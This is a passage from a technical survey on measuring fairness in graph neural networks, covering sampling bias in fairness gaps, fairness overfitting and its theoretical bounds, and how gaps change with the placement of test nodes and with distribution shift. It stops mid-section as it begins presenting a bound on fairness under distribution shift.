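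Chance can also reverse the direction of a gap. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) describes experiments with a model that predicts people's occupations, using random samples of 10,000 to 120,000 records. The true positive rate for surgeons was usually lower for women than for men, but some of the smaller samples showed the opposite. With samples of 10,000, the model predicted only 41 surgeons in the test set, compared with 903 for samples of 120,000. The paper recommends the simpler comparison of positive rates for small datasets. The training data also varied between samples, so test sampling explains only some of the instability.

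### Why averaging over many splits doesn't help

Researchers often repeat an experiment with several random splits and report the average absolute gap. Using more splits makes this average more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the whole-graph gap, because positive and negative gaps can't cancel when their absolute values are averaged. In the German Credit example, the whole-graph gap is zero, but the average over thousands of splits would settle at 4.3 points.

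Averaging the signed gaps does solve this problem, because the average signed test gap over all possible splits equals the signed whole-graph gap. With 20 random splits of German Credit, the average signed gap would typically be within about 1.2 points of zero, since 5.4/√20 = 1.2. Some papers already define the gaps without an absolute value, including *Bridging the Fairness Divide* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which does so for both the parity gap and the equal opportunity gap.

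The upward bias also makes it hard to compare methods. On German Credit, the expected absolute test gap is 4.3 points for a model with no whole-graph gap, 4.6 for a model with a two-point gap, and 6.0 for a model with a five-point gap. A method that reduced the whole-graph gap from two points to zero would therefore lower the average reported test gap by only 0.3 points.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this problem affects many measures of disparity. They use Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an absolute value is at least as large as the absolute value of the average. In simulations with 5,000 people divided into five to 150 groups, all six measures they tested overstated the true differences. The overstatement grew as the number of groups rose and each group became smaller.

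One of their simulations has 100 groups of 50 people and a model that is right 80% of the time for every group. The true variance between groups is zero, but the observed accuracy rates have an expected variance of 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032, or a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. A bar chart of the 100 rates would show large differences between groups that the model treats equally well.

Their solution is to estimate the variance that comes from sampling and subtract it. For two groups and a finite graph, the same idea gives

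corrected squared gap = (test gap)² − (1 − f) × (S_A²/m_A + S_B²/m_B),

with both S² estimated from the test nodes. Lum and colleagues leave out the factor 1 − f, because they treat the people in the data as a sample from an unlimited population instead of a finite graph.

Suppose the squared test gaps on German Credit average 36 over many splits, with gaps in percentage points. Subtracting the sampling variance of about 29 leaves about 7, so the whole-graph gap is typically about 2.6 points. For a single split, the corrected value is often negative, and Lum and colleagues then set it to zero. Averaging the corrected values first is better, because setting each negative value to zero would bring back some of the upward bias.

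The corrected squared gap can also show unfairness that cancels out when signed gaps are averaged. Most experiments retrain the model for each split, so one model might favour women by ten points and the next might favour men by ten. Their signed gaps would average to zero even though both models are unfair.

Bootstrap intervals need a further correction because a bootstrap resamples the people in the test set with replacement, which adds sampling noise to data that already contain it. In the simulation with 100 equal groups, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero in 1,000 repetitions, whether or not Lum and colleagues subtracted the original sampling variance. When they also subtracted the noise added by the bootstrap, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero.

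The correction can change the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained an income classifier on census records and compared true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The ordinary intervals excluded zero for both race and age, which suggests clear disparities, but the corrected intervals included zero, so the data were also compatible with equal rates.

### FairProp's zero gap in regression

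Fairness in node regression is usually measured by the mean gap, the difference between the groups' average predictions. Kariotakis and Konar tested FairProp on credit scores in German Credit and on users' profile completion percentages in the two Pokec graphs. Gender is the sensitive attribute in all three datasets. The table shows averages over 20 runs for plain APPNP and APPNP with the FairProp shift.

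| Graph | Mean absolute error, APPNP | Mean absolute error, FairProp | Mean gap, APPNP | Mean gap, FairProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.404 | 0.481 | 0.089 | 0.000 |
| Pokec-z | 0.199 | 0.200 | 0.091 | 0.000 |
| Pokec-n | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.152 | 0.000 |

FairProp's mean gap also has a standard deviation of 0.000 over the 20 runs on every graph. Making the group averages equal barely raises the error on the Pokec graphs but raises it by 19% on German Credit. Allowing a small difference between the averages lowers the German Credit error to 0.448.

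In regression, FairProp guarantees a mean gap of zero over the whole graph, apart from rounding error, regardless of the data, the split or the quality of the predictions. It propagates the prediction itself, a single number per node, and its last step shifts every node's value so that both groups have the same average over all nodes. No softmax or cut-off then changes these values.

If the test nodes are instead chosen at random, with 172 from one group and 78 from the other as in German Credit, the expected absolute gap is 0.094 times the standard deviation of the predictions within each group. The average gap rounds to 0.000 only if it is below 0.0005, which requires a standard deviation below about 0.005. The model would have to give almost the same credit score to every client. On a Pokec graph with two equal groups and a quarter of the nodes in the test set, the standard deviation would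 have to be below about 0.05, which is less extreme but still small compared with the average error of 0.2.

The most likely explanation is that the reported mean gaps cover all nodes. This is an inference, because Kariotakis and Konar don't say which nodes the gaps cover or how large each part of the split is, and they provide the code only as supplementary material. But they define the mean gap over all nodes, and they present the zeros as confirming a theoretical result that also concerns all nodes.

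If this reading is correct, the zeros show that the code carries out the shift correctly, but they aren't evidence about held-out nodes. If FairProp's predictions on German Credit had a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group, the expected gap on a random quarter of the nodes would be about 0.019. The smallest gaps the paper reports for other methods on this graph are 0.017, for FairGAT and FairWalk. FairProp might still be the fairest method on test nodes, but we can't tell from the regression table.

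The classification results raise a similar doubt. On Credit, FairProp has an average parity gap of 0.4 points and an accuracy of 80.8%. By Qian and colleagues' counts, 77.9% of the clients have a positive label, so predicting positive for everyone would be about 77.9% accurate. To gain another 2.9 points, FairProp must give a negative prediction to at least 2.9% of the clients. Even at that minimum, chance alone would produce an expected gap of about 0.5 points on a random quarter of the nodes, or about 0.8 points if the model gives negative predictions to 10% of the clients. A reported gap of 0.4 points is therefore slightly surprising for a random quarter, but a larger test set could also explain it, as could using the same split in all 20 runs if that split happened to have a small gap.

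FnRGNN is the only method in the comparison that its developers designed for fair node regression. In *FnRGNN*, Park and Lim (2025) report the mean gap and the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which one group's predictions would have to move to match the other group's distribution. This distance can't be smaller than the difference between the two groups' average predictions. But the distance reported for FnRGNN is smaller than the mean gap on all four graphs, for example 0.022 compared with 0.142 on German Credit. The two measures must therefore cover different nodes or use predictions on different scales, and Park and Lim don't specify which nodes either measure covers.

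## Can a method overfit fairness to the training nodes?

A model's fairness gap can be smaller on the training nodes than elsewhere, even when the split is random, because training uses those nodes to choose the model. For a model fixed in advance, chance makes the signed training gap too high about as often as too low. But a developer who looks for a small training gap tends to pick a model whose gap is small partly by chance, so the chosen model's training gap tends to underestimate its gap on other nodes.

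Suppose a developer trains 100 models, and each would favour men by six percentage points over a very large number of people. On the training nodes, each model's measured gap varies by chance around six points, with a standard deviation of three points. If these errors are independent, there is an 84% probability that at least one model has a training gap within half a point of zero. The developer picks that model, but it still favours men by six points on average on new nodes. Training a neural network with a fairness penalty is a similar search over far more candidates.

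Averaging over many random splits doesn't remove this bias, because the same selection happens on every split. The systematic difference that remains is fairness overfitting.

### Equal opportunity and memorised labels

The equal opportunity gap requires true labels, so a training penalty on it can use only labelled nodes. If a flexible network predicts every training label correctly, the true positive rate on the training nodes is 100% in both groups and the training gap is zero, whatever the network predicts for other nodes. The penalty is then also zero, and increasing its weight has no effect. Penalties usually compare predicted probabilities rather than decisions, so in practice they shrink gradually as the predicted probabilities approach the training labels.

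For example, a bank's labelled clients might include 320 creditworthy men and 80 creditworthy women. A network that memorises all 400 labels approves everyone in both groups, so its training gap is zero. Among new clients, it might approve 90% of the creditworthy men but only 75% of the creditworthy women, because it had fewer women to learn from. The penalty can't correct this 15-point gap because the gap doesn't exist on the training nodes.

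In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) assume for their theory that the model classifies every training example correctly and so satisfies the fairness constraint perfectly on the training data. They mostly study equalised odds, which requires equal rates of correct predictions across groups, both among people with positive labels and among people with negative labels. When they trained image classifiers on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the difference between training and test results was more than ten times as large for equalised odds as for classification error.

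A network can overfit fairness without memorising every label. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, trained a small neural network on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend. Their equal opportunity constraint limited how far each group's positive rate, among people with positive labels, could exceed the overall rate. Without the constraint, the network broke this limit by only 0.4 points on the training data, which left almost nothing to correct there, but by 4.6 points on the test data. Imposing the constraint on the training data lowered the test violation only to 3.8 points and left the error rates unchanged, at 21.6% in training and 35.3% in testing.

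A network that has memorised its labels can still have a statistical parity gap. Qian and colleagues report positive labels for 72.3% of the larger gender group in German Credit and 64.8% of the smaller one. A network that reproduces every label therefore has a parity gap of 7.5 points, and a parity penalty still has an effect.

Cotter and colleagues' results on Adult, a set of census records, show that a network can overfit the labels without overfitting parity. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000, and the constraint requires each group's positive rate to be at least 80% of the overall rate. An unconstrained network clearly overfitted the labels, with an error of 10.2% in training and 15.6% in testing, but its parity violation was almost the same on both sets, at 7.7 and 7.5 points. Imposing the constraint on the training data reduced the violation to zero there and to 1.1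 points on the test data. So parity can overfit too, but the constraint still removed most of the violation on the test data.

Since statistical parity needs no labels, a developer who knows every node's group can also impose it on unlabelled nodes. The shift that Kariotakis and Konar apply in FairProp has no trainable parameters, so training can't fit it to the labelled nodes.

However, memorised labels can still produce a gap on the test nodes. Suppose half of the German Credit nodes are training nodes, the model reproduces their labels exactly, and its decisions satisfy parity over the whole graph. The training nodes have a 7.5-point gap in favour of the larger group, so the test nodes must have a 7.5-point gap in favour of the smaller one. This gap would favour the smaller group on almost every random split, unlike a gap due to chance. Few models reproduce every label, but a smaller gap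 can occur whenever a model fits the training labels more closely than the test labels.

### Fairness generalisation error

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, give a formal definition of fairness overfitting. For a model W and a set A of people, let

gap(W, A) = | (sum of outputs in group 0) / (n₀ + 2) − (sum of outputs in group 1) / (n₁ + 2) |,

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people from each group in A, and every output lies between 0 and 1. Adding 2 avoids division by zero when a group is absent, and makes little difference otherwise. The fairness generalisation error is

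E[ gap(W, A′) − gap(W, A) ],

where A is the training set and A′ is a new sample of the same size from the same population. A positive value means that the model is less fair on new people than on the people it learned from.

Comparing training and test samples of the same size helps separate overfitting from chance, which inflates absolute fairness gaps more in small samples. With 600 training nodes and 200 test nodes, the test gap is often larger on average, even for a model that never used the training nodes. With equal sizes, such a model has the same average gap on both samples.

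The main bound of Laakom and colleagues uses subsets u of m people from the training set:

error ≤ average over all u of √( (m/2) × E[ (1/(n₀ᵘ + 2) + 1/(n₁ᵘ + 2))² ] × I(W; Vᵤ) ).

- The number m can be anything from 2 to the size n of the training set. It is a choice in the mathematics and doesn't affect training.
- The counts n₀ᵘ and n₁ᵘ are the numbers of people from each group in the subset. The sum of the two fractions is the most that the gap can change when one person in the subset changes.
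- Vᵤ contains the features and groups of the people in the subset, but not their labels.
- I(W; Vᵤ) is the mutual information between the model and these data, which measures how much the model reveals about them. It is zero if the model is independent of the data.

The proof starts with the effect of changing one person, then applies the Efron–Stein inequality, which bounds the variance of a quantity by adding up the effects of changing each input separately. The mutual information bounds how much the average gap can differ between people in the training data and unseen people.

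The bound depends on sample size and group balance. If m = n and the group sizes are treated as fixed, the bound for 1,000 people in two equal groups is 0.089√I. With groups of 900 and 100, it rises to 0.244√I, because one person has much more influence on the average of the small group. With 4,000 people in equal groups, it is 0.045√I. If I is 1, these bounds are 8.9, 24.4 and 4.5 percentage points.

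More data helps only if the mutual information grows more slowly than the sample. A large network's weights can reveal a lot about the training data, and the bound may then exceed 100 points. Laakom and colleagues therefore use a different version of the bound in their experiments. They draw n pairs of people and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair to train on and which to test on. Their tightest bound depends on how much a difference between two fairness gaps reveals about one coin toss. This is at most one bit, and it is much easier to estimate than the information in thousands of weights.

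They also derive a bound for equalised odds, which depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and label. In German Credit, this is the 109 clients with a bad credit risk among the 310 in the smaller gender group. With all 1,000 clients as the sample, the bound is about 0.40√I, compared with 0.10√I for parity. The difference is partly because their equalised odds measure adds two gaps, one for each label. The mutual information in this version also includes the labels.

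### How much neural networks overfit fairness

Laakom and colleagues trained neural networks on COMPAS and Adult, with gender or race as the sensitive attribute. For each training set size, they drew 21 samples and divided each one at random 50 times, for a total of 1,050 runs. They compared ordinary training with several fairness penalties.

On COMPAS with gender as the sensitive attribute, ordinary training and all three parity penalties tested showed fairness overfitting, especially with small training sets. Some penalties reduced the generalisation error slightly, but others increased it, sometimes to twice its level under ordinary training. A penalty can therefore make the training gap a less reliable guide to the test gap. The bounds followed the measured errors closely, and for parity the relationship was roughly linear.

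The bound is smallest when the groups are equal in size, so Laakom and colleagues tried drawing half of every training batch from each group. The table shows parity gaps on the COMPAS test set, in percentage points, with gender as the sensitive attribute. DiffDP penalises the difference between the groups' average predictions, while HSIC and Prejudice Remover penalise statistical dependence between predictions and groups.

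| Method | 250 people, ordinary batches | 250 people, balanced batches | 2,500 people, ordinary batches | 2,500 people, balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| HSIC | 10.1 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Prejudice Remover | 12.8 | 10.6 | 13.6 | 12.6 |

Balancing reduced the gap in every case, but by very different amounts. Laakom and colleagues describe the reduction as an order of magnitude, which fits HSIC with 2,500 people but not Prejudice Remover. On Adult with 20,000 people and race as the sensitive attribute, balancing lowered the DiffDP gap only from 8.4 to 6.3 points.

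These are test gaps, not differences between training and test gaps, so they don't show that balancing works by reducing overfitting. The HSIC results suggest instead that the penalty worked poorly on unbalanced batches, even for the training data. Overfitting should decline as the training set grows, but with ordinary batches the gap was about 10 points with both 250 and 2,500 people, and balancing removed most of it.

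### When a training gap is evidence about the population

Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, proved a bound on the distance between the training gap and the gap in the whole population. Let π₀ and π₁ be the two groups' shares of the population. If the model's mutual information with the features and groups of its n training people is at most κ, then

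E| population gap − training gap | ≤ (1/π₀ + 1/π₁) √( (κ + ln 2) / (2n) ).

The training gap in this theorem divides by the groups' true population shares. Dividing by the group counts in the sample instead would add another error term.

The bound approaches zero only if κ grows more slowly than n and neither group's share shrinks towards zero too quickly. With 10,000 people, κ = 5 and equal groups, the bound is 6.7 percentage points. If one group makes up 10% of the population, the bound rises to 18.7 points. Lowering it to five points would require about 18,200 people with equal groups, or about 140,600 with the smaller group at 10%.

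Even if κ is zero, the bound is 2.4 points for 10,000 people in equal groups. This theorem bounds the absolute error of the training gap, including error due to chance, whereas Laakom and colleagues' definition covers only overfitting.

The theorem is of little use for a network that memorises its data. With equal groups, the bound exceeds 100 points once κ reaches an eighth of a nat per training person, or about 0.18 bits. The network's fairness may still carry over, but the theorem can't rule out failure.

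Zamani and colleagues also show that a model's training gap can be misleading even if the model reveals little about people's groups, because it might still memorise their other features. For a model that learns in several steps, κ is the sum of the information that each step adds about the training data. This sum must include any information added by using those data to choose a checkpoint or decide when to stop.

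### Separate data for the model and the constraints

Researchers had proposed remedies well before these bounds. In 2017, Woodworth and colleagues trained a predictor on one dataset and used another to fit a small correction for equalised odds. Cotter and colleagues extended the idea to other constraints in 2018. Their method uses one half of the data to fit the model's parameters and the other half to decide how heavily to penalise each constraint:

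1. The algorithm updates the model on the first half, using the current penalty weights.
2. It measures each constraint on the second half.
3. If the model violates a constraint there, the algorithm raises that constraint's weight and updates the model again.

This solves the vanishing penalty problem, because a model that has memorised the first half can still violate a constraint on the second. The second half affects the model only through the penalty weights, so the model has little room to overfit that half when there are few constraints. Cotter and colleagues prove bounds on the constraint error that depend on the number of constraints and the size of the second half, but not on the complexity of the model. These bounds apply to idealised versions of the algorithm, while the experiments use simpler versions.

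The table compares the two approaches for one of these algorithms, averaged over 100 runs. The one-dataset approach uses all the training data for both purposes. Violations are in percentage points and errors in percent, both measured on test data.

| Dataset | Violation, one dataset | Violation, two datasets | Error, one dataset | Error, two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.1 | 0.5 | 15.6 | 16.9 |
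| COMPAS | 3.8 | 0.4 | 35.3 | 37.8 |
| Business Entity Resolution | 7.3 | 7.2 | 22.2 | 22.1 |

The largest improvement was on COMPAS, where the equal opportunity constraint had almost no effect with a single dataset. But the method raised the error on Adult and COMPAS, because the model's parameters are trained on only half of the data. It had no real benefit on Business Entity Resolution, a Google dataset with 19 constraints on matching business descriptions. In simulations, it helped most with the largest networks, as one would expect if the problem is overfitting.

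### Larger margins for small groups

Four years later, Deng and colleagues addressed the same problem by changing the classification loss. An example's margin is the score of its true label minus the highest score of any other label. Their theory gives an upper bound on error and unfairness that is higher when a group has fewer examples or smaller margins, so larger margins can compensate for having few examples.

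FIFA subtracts an amount Δ from the score of the true label during training. A photograph with scores of 0.60 for the correct label and 0.59 for the other normally counts as correct. If Δ is 0.02, the loss treats it as a mistake, and training continues to push the scores apart. For label i and group a,

Δ = C / ñᵢ^(1/4) + δ(i, a).

Here C sets the overall size of the margins, and ñᵢ is an adjusted sample size that is smaller when the label is rare or one of its groups is small. The extra term δ is zero for the largest group with that label, and the developer tunes it for the others. Suppose 1,000 examples have the same label and the method weights fairness and accuracy equally. If the groups have 900 and 100 members instead of 500 each, the first term of Δ is 17% larger. This calculation requires the sensitive attribute only during training.

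Deng and colleagues tested FIFA on CelebA, where the task is to predict whether a person has blond hair and gender is the sensitive attribute. The table shows violations of equalised odds in percentage points. The tolerance is the violation that the fairness algorithm allows during training. LDAM is an earlier loss whose margins depend only on how common each label is.

| Tolerance | Standard loss, training | Standard loss, test | LDAM, training | LDAM, test | FIFA, training | FIFA, test |
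|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7 | 20.3 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 17.9 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 11.4 | 26.2 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

Training with the standard loss strongly overfits fairness, with test violations 8 to 15 points higher than training violations. FIFA's advantage is harder to judge, because Deng and colleagues chose each method's settings by their loss on the test set, and FIFA had more settings to tune. Its test violations are therefore biased downward, as training gaps usually are, which may be why they are lower than the training violations at two of the three tolerances. Deng and colleagues found an advantage for FIFA again when they repeated the experiment 20 times, but they used the same settings chosen on the test set.

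Logistic regression, a much simpler model, showed little overfitting to correct. Without FIFA, its test violation on Adult and a Dutch census dataset was at most 0.64 points above its training violation. Yet with FIFA at the 1% tolerance on Adult, the test violation was 2.8 points, compared with 7.9 in training. Better generalisation alone can't easily explain a test violation so far below the training violation, and selection on the test set is a plausible reason.

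Later work measured the problem more directly. Laakom and colleagues also address group imbalance with balanced batches, but their paired design compares training and test gaps on sets of equal size.

### What changes on a graph

All of this theory assumes independent samples, and the experiments use tables or images. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) argues that fairness tests designed for independent data are poorly suited to graphs, because message passing lets nodes affect each other's predictions.

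The sensitivity term in Laakom and colleagues' bound shows one way the theory can fail on graphs. With two groups of 500 independent people, changing one person moves the parity gap by at most about 0.4 percentage points. On a graph, a person might have 30 neighbours in the same group. If changing that person's features reversed the predictions for all 30 neighbours, the gap could move by another six percentage points. A second layer of message passing would extend the effect to the neighbours' neighbours. A similar bound for graphs would need to limit how many predictions one node can influence.

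Fairness generalisation error compares the training set with a sample the model has never seen. The transductive setting also conflicts with this definition, because test nodes have already influenced the model through their features and edges. If the fairness penalty included them too, the test gap can be smaller than it would be on unseen nodes.

Equal opportunity could be especially easy to overfit when labels are scarce. Dai and Wang used only 500 labels on Pokec-z. The two-dataset method would have to split those further, which would make its measurements of the constraint less precise. Balanced batches are also hard to transfer to graphs, because choosing equal numbers of training nodes from each group doesn't balance the neighbours whose features enter their predictions.

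There is little direct evidence about the size of this problem on graphs. Studies that report training and test gaps side by side seem uncommon in graph research. FairProp's main results, for example, give a single gap for each method and graph. The closest comparison is Krasanakis and colleagues' rescaling baseline, which equalised the groups' average scores over the whole graph but not on the test nodes. That baseline fits only one constant per group, so memorisation by a flexible model can't explain the difference.

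For accuracy, there is better evidence that a node's position relative to the training nodes matters. *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) proves a stronger guarantee for groups of test nodes whose features, after aggregation over neighbours, are close to those of the training nodes. In its experiments, test nodes more steps away from the training set tended to have lower accuracy. The paper also warns that a training node close to many test nodes may bias their predictions towards its own label.

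These results concern accuracy rather than parity or equal opportunity, but they suggest how a model could have no fairness gap on the training nodes and a large one on the test nodes. If most labelled nodes lie in one group's part of the network, a model can fit every training label and still miss many positive nodes in the other group.

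## What happens when the test nodes differ from the training nodes?

Nodes in a graph aren't independent samples. Two friends who share most of their neighbours have almost the same value after message passing, so a model that has learned from one friend's label learns little more from the other's. So a hundred labelled clients in one close-knit town provide less information about the rest of the country than a hundred spread across it. Labels often cluster like this. For example, a bank that began in one city has repayment records mostly from that city, and perhaps mostly from men.

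*Structural Alignment Improves Graph Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) distinguishes two ways a training graph and a test graph can differ. In a feature shift, nodes with the same label have different features in the two graphs. For example, creditworthy clients might earn more in one region than in another. In a structure shift, the joint distribution of labels and edges differs, either because some labels are more common in one graph or because nodes with given labels connect differently.

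Neither definition involves the sensitive attribute, so a fairness gap can change without either kind of shift. Suppose a model doesn't use gender, and two cities have the same distribution of features, edges and labels, so the model approves half of the clients in each. In the first city, it approves half of the women and half of the men. In the second, the features that lead to approval are more common among men, so it approves a quarter of the women and three quarters of the men. Its accuracy is the same in both cities, but the parity gap rises from zero to 50 percentage points.

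### Distance from the training nodes

In *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, Ma, Deng and Mei prove a bound that doesn't require independent nodes. They treat the graph and its features as fixed and only the labels as random. Each node's label depends on its aggregated features, meaning its own features combined with those of its neighbours. The training set and the test subgroup can be any two non-overlapping sets of nodes.

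The bound depends on how far the subgroup lies from the training set. If z_i contains the aggregated features of node i, the distance is

ε = max over test nodes j of ( min over training nodes i of ‖z_i − z_j‖ ).

For a subgroup of test nodes, ε is the largest distance from any node to its nearest training node. Suppose each node's aggregated features are a single number, and the training nodes have values of 0.3 and 0.5. A subgroup with values of 0.35 and 0.5 has an ε of 0.05, while one with values of 0.6 and 0.9 has an ε of 0.4. A single test node far from every training node therefore makes ε large for its whole subgroup.

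With high probability over the training labels, the theorem states that

subgroup error ≤ training error + O( cKε + (b Σ‖W‖² / N^α) (8ε/γ)^(2/L) + terms that vanish as N grows ).

- The training error counts a training node as wrong unless its true label outscores every other label by more than a margin γ.
- K is the number of classes, and c limits how quickly the label probabilities change with the aggregated features.
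- The classifier has L layers with weights W, and its widest hidden layer has b units.
- N is the number of training nodes, and α is a constant between 0 and 1/4.

More training nodes shrink every term except cKε, which falls only if the new nodes lie closer to the subgroup. The other terms shrink slowly. With α = 0.2, ten times as many training nodes reduce the second term by only 37%. The constants inside O(·) are unspecified, so the bound can't give an error in percentage points, but it predicts that distant subgroups are at greater risk.

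The theorem also requires strong assumptions. Each training node must be close to the same number of test nodes, and no test node may be close to two training nodes. The theorem also assumes that the subgroup's expected loss rarely exceeds the training loss by much more than an amount proportional to ε, which already assumes part of the conclusion.

The experiments support the prediction more directly. Ma and colleagues trained four kinds of graph neural network on three citation networks and two networks of Amazon products, using 20 labelled nodes per class, or 140 in total for Cora, a citation network with seven classes. They sorted 1,000 test nodes by distance from the training set, divided them into five subgroups of 200, and repeated this for 40 random splits. Accuracy fell as distance increased for every pairing of model and citation network except the model APPNP on Cora. The product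 networks gave similar results.

Accuracy also fell with distance for an ordinary neural network that ignores the edges, perhaps because nearby nodes have similar features. When Ma and colleagues added noise to the features, this pattern disappeared for the ordinary network on two of the three citation networks but remained for all four graph neural networks. So aggregation over neighbours also seems to contribute to the pattern.

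They also tested a biased choice of training nodes. For one class, they drew 15 of the 20 training nodes from the most central tenth of the graph, and for the other classes they drew 15 from the least central tenth. The graph networks then wrongly assigned many more nodes to the class with central training nodes, but the ordinary network was much less affected. If a bank's known defaulters were unusually well connected, its model might reject too many of the people around them.

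These results are about accuracy, and equal accuracy doesn't imply equal treatment. For example, a lender might use a model to assess 100 women and 100 men, with 50 creditworthy people in each group. If the model rejects ten creditworthy women and approves ten men who will default, but makes no other mistakes, its accuracy is 90% for both groups. But it approves 40 women and 60 men, so the parity gap is 20 points. The equal opportunity gap is also 20 points.

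A bound on errors among creditworthy women and creditworthy men would limit the equal opportunity gap. But the theorem requires subgroups to be fixed before the labels are drawn, so it doesn't cover subgroups defined by their true labels.

### Opposite gaps in two communities

Even with no difference in accuracy, the average over the whole graph can be fair because opposite gaps in different parts of it cancel out. The next example has two communities of 2,000 people.

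| Community | Women approved | Men approved | Signed gap (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 700 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | +20 points |
| South | 300 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | −20 points |
| Whole graph | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 0 |

If the test set is a random quarter of each group, the expected absolute gap is about 2.2 points and is due entirely to chance. If the same number of test nodes all come from North, the gap is about 20 points on every draw. If three quarters of the test nodes come from North, the gap averages 10 points.

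Equalising averages over the whole graph can create this pattern. Suppose women and men both average 0.5 in North, while in South women average 0.3 and men 0.7. Over the whole graph, women average 0.4 and men 0.6. Adding 0.1 to every woman's score and subtracting 0.1 from every man's removes the overall gap and halves the one in South, but creates a new gap of 0.2 in North. FairProp shifts scores by an amount that varies with a node's position, which might reduce this effect, but it still constrains only the averages over the whole graph.

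*On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (2022) argues for looking at local neighbourhoods because some in the Pokec data differ sharply from the graph as a whole.

Loveland and Koutra (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, analyse one way in which gaps can differ between neighbourhoods. A node's local homophily is the share of its neighbours that have the same label. They consider a simple linear network and a training set in which the label always matches the group, so that the network can't tell which of the two it should use. They then compare two test nodes that have the same label and the same local homophily t but belong to different groups. The difference in their expected scores for the correct label is

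(k/n) × μ_s² / (μ_l² + μ_s²) × (1 + d(2t − 1)) / (1 + d(2h − 1)).

Here k/n is the share of training nodes in group 0, μ_l and μ_s measure how strongly the features reveal the label and the group, respectively, d is the number of neighbours, and h is the homophily of the whole graph.

Loveland and Koutra's formula doesn't support their conclusion that the difference grows as t moves away from h in either direction. With k/n = 1/2, equal values of μ_l and μ_s, ten neighbours and h = 0.8, the difference is 0.25 for a typical node with t = 0.8 and rises to 0.39 at t = 1. As t decreases from 0.8, the difference shrinks to zero at t = 0.45, then becomes negative, reaching −0.32 at t = 0. One set of weights can therefore favour opposite groups in different neighbourhoods, and these gaps can cancel over the whole graph.

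Loveland and Koutra controlled how much local homophily differed between the training and test nodes. They used three real graphs and others that they created by rewiring edges. One of the real graphs contains 11,758 crowdsourcing workers. The task is to predict who was banned, and the groups are English speakers and others. Unfairness, measured by statistical parity, increased by up to 24% on the real graphs and up to 30% on the rewired ones. The largest increases occurred in a graph where most edges join nodes with the same label, when the test nodes differed most from the training nodes and most of their neighbours had other labels.

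### New nodes and new edges

In the inductive setting, a developer computes a correction before the test nodes exist. Suppose a graph has 100 women with an average score of 0.4 and 100 men with an average of 0.6. Shifting both groups to the overall average adds 0.1 to each woman's score and subtracts 0.1 from each man's. Then 20 new women and 20 new men join, and each new group averages 0.5 before correction. The developer can keep the old shifts, recompute them over all 240 people, or compute separate shifts for the newcomers.

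| Correction | Signed gap, old nodes | Signed gap, new nodes | Signed gap, whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.20 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Frozen | 0 | +0.20 | +0.03 |
| Recomputed over everyone | −0.03 | +0.17 | 0 |
| Separate for new nodes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The frozen correction creates a gap of 0.20 among the newcomers, who had no gap without it. Recomputing the correction makes the whole graph fair again but removes only a sixth of the newcomers' gap, because the 200 old nodes still dominate the averages. Reporting only the whole-graph gap of zero would therefore hide the remaining five-sixths.

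Separate shifts work in this example, but they are noisy for small groups. If scores vary within each group with a standard deviation of 0.2, the averages of 20 women and 20 men would typically differ by about 0.05 through chance alone, and the correction would treat this difference as bias.

Recomputing also changes decisions about people who were already in the graph. In the example, each existing woman's score falls by 0.017 and each existing man's rises by the same amount. With a cut-off of 0.5, a woman with a corrected score of 0.51 would fall to 0.493 and lose her approval because other people had joined.

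New edges can also create a gap between women and men among the old nodes. If links to new nodes raise these women's average from 0.40 to 0.44 before the correction, the frozen shifts leave it at 0.54 and the men's at 0.50.

In FairProp, freezing is even harder to define. Kariotakis and Konar show that when each node has a single output and the propagation has converged, node i moves in proportion to the i-th entry of Q⁻¹a. Here Q is a matrix that depends on the graph's edges, and a contains 1/n₀ for each node in group 0 and −1/n₁ for each node in group 1. For the group means to become equal, the corrected outputs must be

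y − D × Q⁻¹a / (aᵀQ⁻¹a),

where y contains the outputs before correction and D is the difference between the two group means. A new node changes a, a new edge changes Q, and either can change D. A new node also has no entry in the old Q⁻¹a, so the developer would have to invent a shift for it or run the whole procedure again. Running it again requires the sensitive attribute of every new node.

The survey *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* (2025) notes that changes in an evolving graph can amplify previously unnoticed biases. Nodes that start with few edges and gain many need particular care because their neighbourhoods change most.

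### Fairness on a different graph

In *Graph Fairness Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on one graph and used to make predictions on another. They describe their work as the first theoretical analysis of this problem. Their main measure is the equalised odds gap, averaged over the two labels.

They first identify two properties that make a graph likely to produce unfair predictions. One is a large difference between the groups' average features. The other is unbalanced neighbourhoods, where most of a node's neighbours belong to one group, whether or not it is the node's own. If every woman had only male neighbours and every man only female ones, a network could still tell the groups apart after averaging neighbours' features. When both properties are weak in the training graph and strong in the test graph, a model that looks fair in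 training can be unfair in use.

Their bound compares the gaps on the two graphs:

test gap − training gap ≤ C × (sum of four distances).

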